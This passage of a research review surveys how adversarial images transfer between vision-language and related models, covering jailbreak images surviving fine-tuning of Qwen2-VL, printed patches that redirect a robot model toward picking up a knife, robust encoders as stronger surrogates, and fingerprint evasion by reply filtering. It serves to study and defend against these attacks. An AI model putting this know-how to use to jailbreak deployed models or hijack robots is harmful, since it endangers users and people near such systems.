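In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well attacks on a parent VLM transfer to its fine-tuned children, and varied which parts of the model they fine-tuned. They made jailbreak images on Qwen2-VL and tested them on versions they had fine-tuned on 3,927 examples meant to make the model safer. An attack counted as successful only if the reply contained the attacker's intended opening and no refusal phrase. In the table, "ordinary images" come from a standard whole-model attack at four perturbation budgets, from 16/255 to unlimited. The last two columns give success rates for the Simulated Ensemble Attack (SEA), which was designed to survive fine-tuning.

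| Parts trained further | Ordinary images, 2B | Ordinary images, 7B | SEA, 2B | SEA, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the parent itself) | 80–95% | 85–99% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Backbone | 27–52% | 41–71% | 98.9% | 93.1% |
| Backbone and connector | 24–47% | 43–65% | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| Backbone and encoder | 0% | 0% | 96.7% | 89.2% |
| All three | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

Ordinary adversarial images kept between a quarter and three-quarters of their success rate when fine-tuning left the encoder frozen. They failed completely when fine-tuning also updated the encoder, even though the training set had fewer than 4,000 examples. This fits the earlier result for mPLUG-Owl2, whose further-trained CLIP encoder resisted attacks made on plain CLIP.

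Training the connector made little difference here, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' two-stage result suggested that the connector was a likely obstacle. The two findings are compatible because their models started with an untrained connector and were then trained differently. Qwen2-VL's connector had already finished its main training, and fine-tuning on a few thousand examples probably changed it only slightly.

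In the SEA columns, different attacks on the same parent still worked on most requests, so the zeros for ordinary images don't mean that fine-tuning removed the inherited weakness. SEA also rewords the request, so its rates don't measure the effect of the image alone. But without an adversarial image, the reworded requests succeeded less than 9% of the time on every fine-tuned model, so the image clearly contributed.

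Wang, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned only the backbone of the 7B model on 205,000 general-purpose examples. Ordinary images then succeeded on 4–35% of requests, compared with 41–71% after the safety training. The larger dataset seems to have stopped more attacks even though it wasn't meant to teach refusal, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to attribute this to size alone.

The transfer rate in this second experiment also depends heavily on the definition of success. For images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, the fine-tuned model gave the intended opening to only 3.5% of requests, but it failed to refuse 91.0% of them. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have made transfer look nearly perfect. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to fine-tuning, which had weakened the model's safety training. Without any attack, the share of requests it didn't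 refuse had risen from 0.4% to 45.4%. The image may account for the other 46 points, but it's unclear whether the perturbation caused this increase or any unusual image would have.

SEA images made on Qwen2-VL transferred poorly to its successor, Qwen2.5-VL, whose vision encoder Alibaba trained from scratch. The fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL have far more in common with the original model than Qwen2.5-VL does.

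### A robot model and its parent

*TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from a fine-tuned model to its parent. It studied vision-language-action models, which take an image and an instruction and output robot movements. The attack is an optimized printed pattern that lies on the table in front of the robot. The pattern is meant to change the plan that the model writes before it moves, so that the robot carries out a different task from the one the user asked for, such as picking up a knife instead of a carrot.

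The attack used patterns made on a version of the robot model MolmoAct that had been fine-tuned on the RT-1 dataset. The robot completed the attacker's task in 48.05% of trials with this version and in 18.39% with its pretrained parent. Patches of random noise succeeded about 1% of the time in the study's main test, so the attack did transfer to the parent, but its success rate was more than 60% lower there.

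The drop may overstate how much weaker the attack was on the parent. An attack counts as a success only if the robot finishes the attacker's task, and even the MolmoAct model in the main experiments finished only 50.4% of its ordinary tasks without an attack. If the parent is less capable, it may have followed the attacker's plan and then failed to grasp the object. A second measure, which compares the path of the robot's arm with the paths for the two tasks, supports this reading. It runs from −1 (the user's task) to 1 (the attacker's). The score fell from 0.329 to 0.170, while random noise scored −0.377 in the main test. Measured from that noise score, the patterns kept about three-quarters of their effect on the parent's movements.

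Huang and colleagues also tested two variants of another model, InstructVLA. Success was 33.10% on the variant that receives no information about the robot's own position and 9.20% on the variant that does. The two variants differ in their inputs as well as their weights, so this comparison is weaker evidence about fine-tuning.

The study warns of attacks that transfer from a public checkpoint to a private fine-tuned model, but the MolmoAct experiment tested the opposite direction, and transfer may not be equally strong both ways. The experiment also didn't include an unrelated robot model as a victim, so it doesn't show how much of the 18.39% depended on shared ancestry.

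### When the fine-tuning targets adversarial images

Adversarial fine-tuning provides the clearest evidence that direction matters. Mei and colleagues compared plain CLIP ViT-L/14 with FARE and TeCoA, two versions of it that other researchers had trained to resist perturbations of up to 4/255. FARE trains the encoder to match perturbed images with CLIP's original features, while TeCoA trains it to match them with text naming their correct category. All three encoders descend from the same weights and fit into LLaVA-1.5.

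The table shows caption scores after an embedding attack on each encoder. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the three LLaVA models and 16/255 for the other victim models.

| Attack made on | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
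| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Adversarial images made on plain CLIP ruined the captions of LLaVA with CLIP but had almost no effect on LLaVA with FARE. Images made on FARE, however, cut the score of LLaVA with CLIP by two-thirds. OpenFlamingo shows the same pattern. How closely two models are related doesn't depend on which one the attacker starts from, so it can't explain this difference.

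Mei and colleagues attribute the difference in transfer to the kind of perturbation that works against each encoder. Plain CLIP responds strongly to fine, noise-like patterns, so an attack on it uses those patterns and fails on an encoder that has learned not to respond to them. An attack on FARE has to change features that other encoders also rely on.

A toy example shows how this could work. Suppose an attacker has one unit of change to divide between a fine pattern $a$ and a more meaningful pattern $b$. The plain and the robust encoder respond by

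$$\Delta_{\text{plain}}=5a+2b,\qquad \Delta_{\text{robust}}=0.2a+2b .$$

The best attack on the plain encoder puts the whole perturbation into $a$, which changes the plain encoder's features by 5 and the robust encoder's by only 0.2. The best attack on the robust encoder puts the whole perturbation into $b$ and changes both encoders' features by 2. An unrelated encoder might be most sensitive to a different fine pattern $c$, with a response of $5c+2b$. The attack on the plain encoder would leave its features unchanged, while the attack on the robust encoder would still change them by 2.

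This roughly matches the results for plain CLIP and FARE, including those for MiniGPT-4, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, which were all more vulnerable to images made on FARE. It also suggests that the advantage of robust surrogates has little to do with lineage. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested that idea on ImageNet classifiers in *Defense That Attacks*. They made attacks on four small networks and tried them on eight larger ones, using a standard and an adversarially trained version of each. The table gives the victims' average accuracy on 2,000 altered images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, so a lower number means stronger transfer.

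| Attack made on | Standard victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Standard networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust networks were better surrogates for both kinds of victim, although no surrogate had the same architecture as its victim. The advantage held for attacks from convolutional networks to transformers and the reverse, with a minor exception when both networks were transformers. That exception may matter for VLMs, because CLIP ViT-L/14 is a transformer. The benefit for attacks on standard victims was only about 6 points. Standard classifiers evidently share many weak points with each other, which the toy example leaves out.

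Mei and colleagues' explanation also conflicts with some of their own results. They conclude that attacks on more robust encoders usually transfer better. FARE was the more robust of the two encoders in their test, since attacking it cut the score of the LLaVA model that uses it by 53%, compared with 71% for TeCoA. But TeCoA was the better surrogate against all the LLaVA and OpenFlamingo models. FARE was better only against the three VLMs with other encoders, and its lead was small for two of them.

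The attack on FARE also seems to have been far from the best possible. Images made on TeCoA reduced the score of LLaVA with FARE to 25.1, whereas images made on FARE itself with the same perturbation budget reduced it only to 48.6. The training that makes an encoder robust may also make it harder to attack with this objective, in which case its apparent robustness is partly an artefact of the weak attack.

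To support their account, Mei and colleagues plotted how far each attack moved the patch features over 100 steps. They report that the features moved most when plain CLIP was given images made on FARE, even more than when it was given images made on plain CLIP. But the images made on plain CLIP damaged the captions more, with a score of 3.7 compared with 38.7 for those made on FARE. How far the features move is evidently a poor guide to the damage, perhaps because the model depends more on their direction. The plots do fit the failure of plain-CLIP images on FARE, whose features hardly moved.

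FARE is therefore an extreme example of why the amount of training is a poor measure of descent. It should behave almost like CLIP on ordinary images, yet adversarial images made on CLIP fail on it almost completely. A developer could use FARE to protect a model derived from a public encoder, but publishing the robust encoder also gives attackers a better surrogate for several other VLMs.

### Using transfer to detect descent

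If adversarial images transferred only between related models, a developer could use them to find out whether someone had copied a model. The developer would make an image that triggers an unusual response in the original, then check whether the suspected copy responds the same way. Researchers call such an image a fingerprint. Unlike a hidden trigger planted during training, a fingerprint requires no change to the original model, so it also works for models already released.

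*Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) developed this idea for image classifiers. A "conferrable" example transfers to copies of a model but not to models trained independently. On CIFAR-10, the fingerprints gave every retrained copy a higher score than every independent model (an area under the ROC curve of 1.0). Adversarial training from scratch removed the fingerprint. Transfer learning also removed it if the person copying the model had CIFAR-10 data, but not if they had only a related dataset.

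Ordinary adversarial images are poor fingerprints for VLMs. In *Tracking the Copyright of Large Vision-Language Models through Parameter Learning Adversarial Images*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) made images that led LLaVA-1.5 to give a fixed, unrelated answer to an odd prompt, such as "ICLR Conference" in reply to "Detecting copyright." They used 200 photographs with five prompts each and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on six datasets, ranging from questions about paintings to diagrams of molecules. On average, 3% of the images still worked after LoRA fine-tuning and 2% after full fine-tuning.

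These rates are much lower than the 24–71% that jailbreak images kept in Qwen2-VL when its encoder stayed frozen. One likely reason is that the jailbreak images targeted "Sure, here is", a common way to begin an answer, while these images targeted "ICLR Conference", a very unlikely reply to almost anything. The jailbreak images also had to work for many requests at once, which may have made them less dependent on small details of the weights.

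Wang, Tang and colleagues' own method, the Parameter Learning Attack (PLA), aims for a larger margin. While it optimizes the image to produce the target answer $\hat a$ to the prompt $\hat q$, it also trains a temporary copy of the model to resist:

$$\min_{x'}\;\max_{\theta'}\;\mathcal{L}\big(F_{\theta'}(x',\hat q),\,\hat a\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives the target answer. An image that succeeds despite this resistance should also work after real fine-tuning. Images made this way worked in 55% of attempts after LoRA and 52% after full fine-tuning. Adding random noise to the weights during the attack instead gave only 22% and 16%, which suggests that the direction of the weight changes matters as well as their size.

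Longer fine-tuning slightly reduced the success rate of PLA images at first, but the rate levelled off after about four epochs. The number of different training examples made little difference when the number of training steps stayed fixed. The choice of prompt mattered more. After full fine-tuning, the average success rate was 66% for "Please stop." and 40% for "Describe the image." Wang, Tang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained fewer requests like "Please stop.", so the models learned less about such requests and are easier to trigger with them.

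Zhao, Lou and Zheng (2026) later repeated the comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *SIF* and added quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. They also proposed their own fingerprint, using images that lead the model to describe them normally while favouring words from a secret list. A statistical test then checks for those words. The table shows how often each kind of fingerprint survived.

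| Change to the model | Ordinary image | PLA | SIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | 64% | 79% | 89% |
| 4-bit quantization | 31% | 40% | 49% |
| Fine-tuning on LlavaMix | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on TikZ drawings | 2% | 13% | 37% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics | 0% | 37% | 49% |
| Fine-tuning on text in images | 3% | 25% | 59% |
| Fine-tuning on the V7W question set | 5% | 29% | 52% |
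| Fine-tuning on paintings | 7% | 49% | 67% |

Even rounding the weights to four bits, with no further training, stopped more than two-thirds of the ordinary adversarial images from working. These images depend on very precise weight values, so it isn't surprising that few survive fine-tuning. Their survival rates varied more across the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The rate was 51% on the version trained for the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 36% on the one trained on V7W, but only 3–8% on the other four. Some descendants can therefore remain quite vulnerable even when the average survival rate is low.

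**What a match proves.** A fingerprint's value depends on how much more often it works on descendants than on unrelated models:

$$\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{descendant})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{unrelated})}.$$

Even a 2% survival rate could be useful if unrelated models never matched. If images failed independently, 200 of them would have about a 98% chance ($1-0.98^{200}$) of producing at least one match on a descendant. However, their failures aren't independent. On the LlavaMix version, neither ordinary images nor PLA produced any matches, so testing many more images might not have helped.

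The rate for unrelated models is harder to determine. Wang, Tang and colleagues show that PLA images didn't noticeably change the replies of MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL, but neither model uses LLaVA's CLIP encoder. A harder test would use a VLM with that exact encoder but a separately trained connector and backbone. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that such a model wouldn't match, because their whole-model attacks didn't transfer through a shared encoder alone. Until that test is run, a match could mean that two models share an encoder, not that one is a copy of the other.

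According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), earlier fingerprints that accept any unusual output are also vulnerable to false claims of ownership, and newer methods reduce this risk by requiring a specific signature. A wrong answer alone is poor evidence that one model descends from another. Adversarial images made on FARE ruined MiniGPT-4's captions, although MiniGPT-4's encoder doesn't descend from FARE or CLIP.

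The absence of a match is even weaker evidence, because someone hiding a model's origin can filter out the test as well as fine-tune the model. Zhao, Lou and Zheng describe a filter that compares each reply with one from an unrelated VLM and substitutes the unrelated model's reply if the two differ too much. Such a filter easily catches an answer like "ICLR Conference" to a photograph of a skier. SIF's replies are harder to catch because they describe the picture, but its fingerprint still failed in about a third to two-thirds of cases on the fine-tuned LLaVA models.

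## Similar training data and training objectives

Adversarial images sometimes transfer between models that share no weights, as they did from FARE to MiniGPT-4. One possible reason is that networks trained on similar data or with similar objectives develop the same weaknesses independently. An attacker could then craft adversarial images on a model trained on similar images, without access to any of the target model's weights.

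### Predictive but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the best-known argument for this. They consider a classifier that sorts images into two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the most harmful small change to each image:

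$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

Suppose a faint texture has a first average of 0.4, and an attacker can shift its value by 0.6 in the harmful direction. The second average is then $0.4-0.6=-0.2$, so the texture points to the wrong class. The shape of a dog's ears might also have a first average of 0.4, but if the attacker can shift it by only 0.1, its second average is 0.3. Both features help a classifier with ordinary photographs, but only the ear shape helps under attack.

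The argument for transfer has three premises:

- Ordinary image collections contain many features that predict the label but are fragile.
- Standard training rewards accuracy alone, so a network uses these features as readily as the ones people notice.
- Networks that learn from the same kind of data come to use many of the same fragile features, even if their architectures differ.

If all three hold, a perturbation that reverses a fragile feature for one network should mislead the other as well.

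An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports the first two. They changed each photograph in CIFAR-10 slightly, until a trained classifier assigned it to another class, and then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when they had picked the new classes at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they gave all images of one class the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what a person could see in them would misclassify ordinary photographs. The network still got 43.7% right, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the class of ordinary photographs.

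The third premise matters most for transfer, but it has less evidence behind it. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture then did on ordinary photographs, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. This is what we would expect if the argument is right, but the experiment covered only five architectures. All of them learned the same task from the same collection of images, so the experiment doesn't show how similar two collections have to be for attacks to transfer.

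### Objections to the argument

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial images that fool one network but hardly any others. The attack has an extra goal of keeping ten other networks' classifications of the image correct. On CIFAR-10, ordinary targeted attacks with a budget of 8/255 worked on the original network 99.6% of the time and on a newly trained one 52.1% of the time. With the extra goal, the figures were 98.6% and 0.8%. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the network trained on them classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on images from ordinary attacks.

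All of these networks had the same architecture, training data and objective. Similar training therefore doesn't guarantee transfer. Each network has weaknesses of its own as well as shared ones, and an attack can exploit either kind. In a response published with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that fragile features explain every adversarial image. They also said, apparently correctly, that images that neither transfer nor work as useful training data fit their account of transfer.

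*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later raised a stronger objection to the idea that similar data are enough. It tested whether fragile features extracted from a supervised classifier, which is trained on labelled images, are useful to networks trained with other objectives. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, a supervised network trained only on fragile features kept 64.5% of the accuracy it reached with normal images. A diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from images, kept 14.1%. With robust features, the two kept 88.0% and 86.1%.

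Li and colleagues found the same divide when they tested attacks. Adversarial images transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between two ResNet-50s, one supervised and the other trained to match different views of the same image. On this account, a fragile feature is a shortcut for one kind of training task, and networks trained on that kind of task share it. The experiments used small networks and small images, so the divide may be less sharp for encoders that learn from billions of pictures.

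The idea would help explain why DINOv2, which was trained without captions, was the worst surrogate against LLaVA's CLIP encoder. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) reports that, among encoders with identical architectures, attacks made on those trained to classify images transferred much less to models for other tasks than attacks made on those trained with captions. But the two kinds of encoder differed in training data as well as objective. Further training on ImageNet classification could even make CLIP encoders stronger surrogates, so the classification objective doesn't seem to explain the weaker transfer.

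### Sixty deepfake detectors

The best controlled evidence about training data dates from September 2026 and concerns a different kind of model. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira trained 60 classifiers to judge whether a picture of a face is authentic or manipulated. They used every combination of the following:

| Property | Options |
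|---|---|
| Network design (backbone) | three convolutional networks, three transformers |
| Pretraining | ImageNet photographs, or recognizing people's faces |
| Training set | swapped faces, re-enacted expressions, fully synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four |

They then altered 2,000 manipulated faces, within a perturbation budget of 8/255, so that a detector would accept them as authentic. Each detector served as the surrogate for the other 59, which gives 3,540 ordered pairs per attack. They calculated success rates using only images that the victim had judged correctly before the attack.

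Mamede and colleagues compared two attacks, CW-EOT and AutoAttack. CW-EOT looks for an image that fools the surrogate by a clear margin, even after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing robustness, requires neither the margin nor resistance to these changes. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.52%. Weak attacks can't explain these low rates, because both attacks succeeded on the surrogate itself more than 99% of the time.

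To measure the effect of one property, the study compares pairs that are alike in everything else. For example, the surrogate might be a ResNet34 trained on swapped faces and the victim a Swin-T, a transformer, trained on edited faces. Each could have had either kind of pretraining, which gives four pairs, two of which have matching pretraining. The effect of pretraining in this setting is the average success rate of the matched pairs minus that of the mismatched pairs. The study repeats the calculation for every possible setting and averages the results.

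The average rates for CW-EOT across all pairs show how the arithmetic works:

| Surrogate's pretraining | Victim pretrained on ImageNet | Victim pretrained on faces |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 27% | 6% |
| Faces | 12% | 33% |

$$\frac{27+33}{2}-\frac{6+12}{2}=30-9=21\text{ points}.$$

The matched comparison gives 21.25. This is close to the figure from a simple comparison of averages because the study includes every combination of properties. That simple comparison could be far off for released models, which differ in many ways at once.

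The next table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate, with 95% confidence intervals. The last row compares convolutional networks with transformers and leaves out pairs with exactly the same design.

| Shared by surrogate and victim | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
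| Training set | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
| Broad type of network | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

All eight effects remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The best predictor of transfer depended on the attack. Under AutoAttack, a shared design added more than twice as much to transfer as shared pretraining did, and a shared training set added little. Under CW-EOT, shared pretraining and a shared training set were the strongest predictors. These three effects differed significantly between the attacks, and the top of the ranking stayed the same when the researchers left out any one design or training set.

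Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks with the same design respond similarly to small pixel changes, while networks trained on the same data rely on similar cues. Random rotations and shifts may remove perturbations that depend on exact pixel positions and favour those that exploit shared cues, though the study didn't measure this directly. CW-EOT also requires a clear margin of success, so the transformations may not be the only reason for its different pattern.

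Overlapping training data didn't always increase transfer. The generalist detectors were trained on all four kinds of manipulation, including every edited face used to train the edited-face specialists. Yet under CW-EOT, attacks between these two groups succeeded only 13–14% of the time, compared with 24–34% between the generalists and the other specialists. A network trained on several kinds of manipulation may rely mostly on cues from only some of them.

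Six tests found no significant difference between the two directions of transfer between groups of detectors, whereas transfer between plain CLIP and FARE was strongly asymmetric. All of these figures are averages over single surrogates, so they understate what an attacker could do by choosing the best image from many dissimilar surrogates, which matters for attacks on ensembles.

### Separating shared data from shared weights

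Two detectors with the same design and pretraining presumably started from the same weights, so lineage could explain some of these effects. The study's setup makes it possible to check whether it does.

Shared lineage can't explain the effect of training sets. Pairing 12 combinations of design and pretraining for the surrogate with the same 12 for the victim gives 144 settings. The comparison excludes the 12 settings in which surrogate and victim have the same combination, because with the same training set they would be the same detector. In the remaining 132, the two detectors started from different weights. The 19.03 points under CW-EOT are therefore direct evidence that separately trained networks can share weaknesses because they learned from the same data.

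For pretraining, 750 of the 870 comparisons involve two different designs, which can't share weights. Suppose each of the other 120 showed the largest possible effect, 100 points. They would contribute only

$$\frac{120\times 100}{870}\approx 13.8\text{ points}$$

to the average. At least 7 of the 21.25 points under CW-EOT must therefore come from detectors with no weights in common. Under AutoAttack the total effect is only 9.39 points, so the same calculation can't rule out lineage.

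Lineage probably explains much of the advantage of a shared design under AutoAttack. Detectors with different pretraining fooled each other only 2–3% of the time. One in six of those pairs has the same design, so even if these pairs produced every success, their rate could be no higher than about 18%. That caps the effect of a shared design in the 50 comparisons with different pretraining. For the average over all 90 comparisons to reach 22.34, the 40 with the same pretraining must average at least

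$$\frac{90\times 22.34-50\times 18}{40}\approx 28\text{ points}.$$

Sharing an architecture helped the attacker more when the two detectors had also started from the same weights, so the 22.34 points overstate how well architecture alone predicts transfer.

### From face detectors to VLMs

A detector is an image network with a small classification layer on top, so these results apply mainly to a VLM's encoder. A detector also has just two outputs, and an attack only has to move an image across the threshold between them. The results are therefore a better guide to untargeted embedding attacks than to jailbreaks.

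The detectors' training sets are also much narrower than those of CLIP or SigLIP. Detectors trained on one kind of manipulation scored an average of 93.1% at recognizing that kind, where guessing scores 50%. On the full mixture, all 60 detectors averaged 75.3%. Many evidently learned the traces of particular editing methods, and two detectors that depend on the same few traces are easy to fool in the same way. An encoder trained on hundreds of millions of varied pictures has many more cues to use, so sharing training data could have a much smaller effect.

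Pretraining is the closer parallel to CLIP's training, because it gives the network its general visual features. But the ImageNet and face-recognition detectors were pretrained on different images and different tasks, so we can't tell from the 21.25 points which difference mattered. The researchers also trained each of the 60 combinations only once, and another run might give somewhat different results.

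The finding that results depend on the attack is the one most likely to apply to VLMs. Most comparisons of encoders use one type of attack, and another type might change which relationship looks most important. UltraBreak's jailbreaks, for instance, transferred far better than earlier ones, perhaps partly because it uses random transformations.

### ALBEF and TCL

ALBEF and TCL, two older image-text models, allow a test in which the architecture stays the same and the training objective changes. They score how well a caption fits an image, rather than writing answers as VLMs do, and people use them to find images from captions and captions from images. Both have a ViT-B/16 image encoder, a text encoder and a third network that combines the two. According to *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), they differ in the design of the loss that matches images with captions.

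Two studies describe transfer between them in opposite terms. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, report a "significant drop" when attacks move from ALBEF to TCL. Gao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification*, call the success rate between the two "remarkably high". Both used the Flickr30K collection and many of the same attacks, but Lu and colleagues allowed changes of 2/255 to the image and Gao and colleagues 8/255. The table shows how often attacks made on ALBEF stopped a model from ranking a correct caption first:

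| What the attack changes | ALBEF, 2/255 | TCL, 2/255 | ALBEF, 8/255 | TCL, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 52.5% | 3.1% | 93.7% | 24.0% |
| Caption only | 11.6% | 12.6% | 11.6% | 12.6% |
| Both, separately | 65.7% | 17.6% | 95.7% | 39.3% |
| Both, together (Co-Attack) | 77.2% | 15.2% | 97.1% | 39.5% |
| Both, with varied copies (SGA) | 97.2% | 45.4% | 99.9% | 87.9% |

The caption-only results are identical, as expected if the image budget is the main difference between the studies. The two descriptions also refer to different attacks. Lu and colleagues were describing older attacks, which lose more than half their success on TCL even at 8/255. Gao and colleagues were describing newer ones, including SGA, which Lu and colleagues introduced to improve transfer. SGA optimizes against several resized copies of the image and several captions at once.

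Both descriptions are therefore fair, but neither headline figure measures transfer through the image alone, because SGA also changes a word in the caption. The best estimate of the transfer rate with only the image altered is 24.0% at the larger budget, about a quarter of the rate on ALBEF itself.

Gao and colleagues also tested two of OpenAI's CLIP models, one with a transformer as its image encoder and one with a convolutional network. This pair has the opposite relationship to ALBEF and TCL, because the objective is the same and the architectures differ. The image-only success rates at 8/255 were:

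| Surrogate | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP, transformer | CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 93.7% | 24.0% | 10.7% | 14.1% |
| TCL | 35.8% | 99.4% | 10.2% | 14.8% |
| CLIP, transformer | 3.1% | 4.4% | 69.3% | 13.0% |
| CLIP, convolutional | 2.3% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 89.8% |

*A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability* reports that attacks on the transformer CLIP transfer better to the convolutional CLIP than to ALBEF or TCL, and attributes this to the greater similarity of the two CLIP models. The same pattern appears here, but the last column casts doubt on the explanation. Images made on ALBEF and TCL fooled the convolutional CLIP slightly more often than images made on the transformer CLIP did. The convolutional CLIP seems easy to disturb in general. Resizing may account for some of this, since the SGA researchers shrank images from ALBEF and TCL from 384 to 224 pixels before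 testing them on CLIP.

ALBEF and TCL were far more vulnerable to adversarial images made against each other than to those made against either CLIP model. Their different training objectives didn't prevent this transfer. But neither study controlled for the two models' training images or starting weights, so their shared architecture may not be the reason the attacks transferred.

Sharing CLIP's training did seem to help with SGA. At 8/255, SGA succeeded against the convolutional CLIP 53.3% of the time with the transformer CLIP as surrogate, compared with 39.6% with ALBEF and 41.9% with TCL. As with the face detectors, similar training mattered more when the attack had to work on several versions of the image. But the advantage was only 1 to 4 points at 2/255, and SGA's altered captions may explain some of it.

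### CLIP encoders trained on different data

Public CLIP encoders allow a cleaner test of how training data affects transfer, because several share an architecture and objective but were trained on different datasets, such as LAION and DataComp. No published experiment seems to have used them for this purpose.

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used up to 64 CLIP encoders as surrogates to compute one perturbation that works on many different images. At each step, their method favored encoders that the perturbation fooled least and those it had seldom used. The ten encoders it picked most often were trained on several datasets, including MetaCLIP, DFN and DataComp, and the researchers conclude that variety in the surrogates' training data is important. This is weak evidence, because the encoders also differ in size and design, and an encoder that is hard to fool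 isn't necessarily one whose training data make it a useful surrogate.

Another of their observations supports the fragile-pattern argument more directly. Perturbations made on CLIP encoders trained on satellite and aerial images looked like such images. An encoder's training data evidently shape the perturbations that work against it. But perturbations that look alike to a person can still affect the same victim model very differently, so the resemblance doesn't show that training on similar data leads to transfer.

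A proper test of the effect of training data would measure how well attacks transfer between ViT-B/16 encoders trained on the same dataset from different random starting weights, and compare that with transfer between encoders trained on different datasets. The first measurement would show how much transfer remains when encoders differ only in their random starting weights, and any further drop in the second would be the effect of the data. Researchers could then put each frozen encoder into otherwise identical VLMs to see whether the effect also appears in the VLMs' answers.

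No study isolates the effect of training data for full VLMs either. The closest evidence is the captioning experiment on LLaVA, where CLIP ViT-B/16 had little advantage over SigLIP despite being trained on the same images as LLaVA's encoder. Similar data in the later stages of training don't seem to be enough to make jailbreak images transfer, since these images failed to transfer even between Prismatic models trained on largely the same examples. Dataset names may also be a poor guide to how similar two encoders are, because datasets gathered from the web probably overlap and large networks may learn to represent images in similar ways from different datasets.

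## Measured similarity as a predictor of transfer

Labels such as "same encoder family" have predicted transfer poorly for several pairs of models. mPLUG-Owl2's encoder started from CLIP's weights but was barely affected by attacks on CLIP, while MiniGPT-4's encoder shares no weights with CLIP and was much more vulnerable. A similarity measure computed from the two models might predict transfer better, because it would reflect how they behave now rather than how their developers made them. Researchers have proposed several such measures, but most compare models on ordinary inputs, and two models that agree on ordinary photographs can still respond differently to altered ones.

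### Changing the input and changing the features

Gupta and colleagues begin with two simple networks for which the answer can be exact. The first turns an image $x$ into a vector of $H$ features, $\phi(x)$, and combines them into one score with weights $w$. The second has the same features in different coordinates, which an invertible matrix $Q$ describes, and its weights compensate for the difference:

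$$s(x)=w^\top\phi(x),\qquad \tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^\top w .$$

The matrix cancels out, so both networks compute the same function:

$$\tilde s(x)=\tilde w^\top\tilde\phi(x)=w^\top Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x)=s(x).$$

This holds for every image, including every altered one. A change to the pixels therefore does exactly the same harm to both networks.

Now suppose the attacker leaves the pixels alone and adds a vector $d$ directly to the features. The first network's score changes by $w^\top d$. The second network's score becomes

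$$w^\top Q\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)+d\big)=s(x)+w^\top Q\,d ,$$

so the harm is equal only if $w^\top Q\,d=w^\top d$. Gupta and colleagues state the condition as $w^\top Q=w^\top$, which guarantees equal harm for every possible $d$. A single attack needs less, because the two sides have to agree only for the one direction it uses.

How likely is that? Gupta and colleagues work out the case in which $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection. For a vector $d$ of fixed length, the best attack on the first network points along $w$. The share of the harm that carries over to the second network is then

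$$R=\frac{w^\top Q\,w}{\|w\|^2}=\cos\theta ,$$

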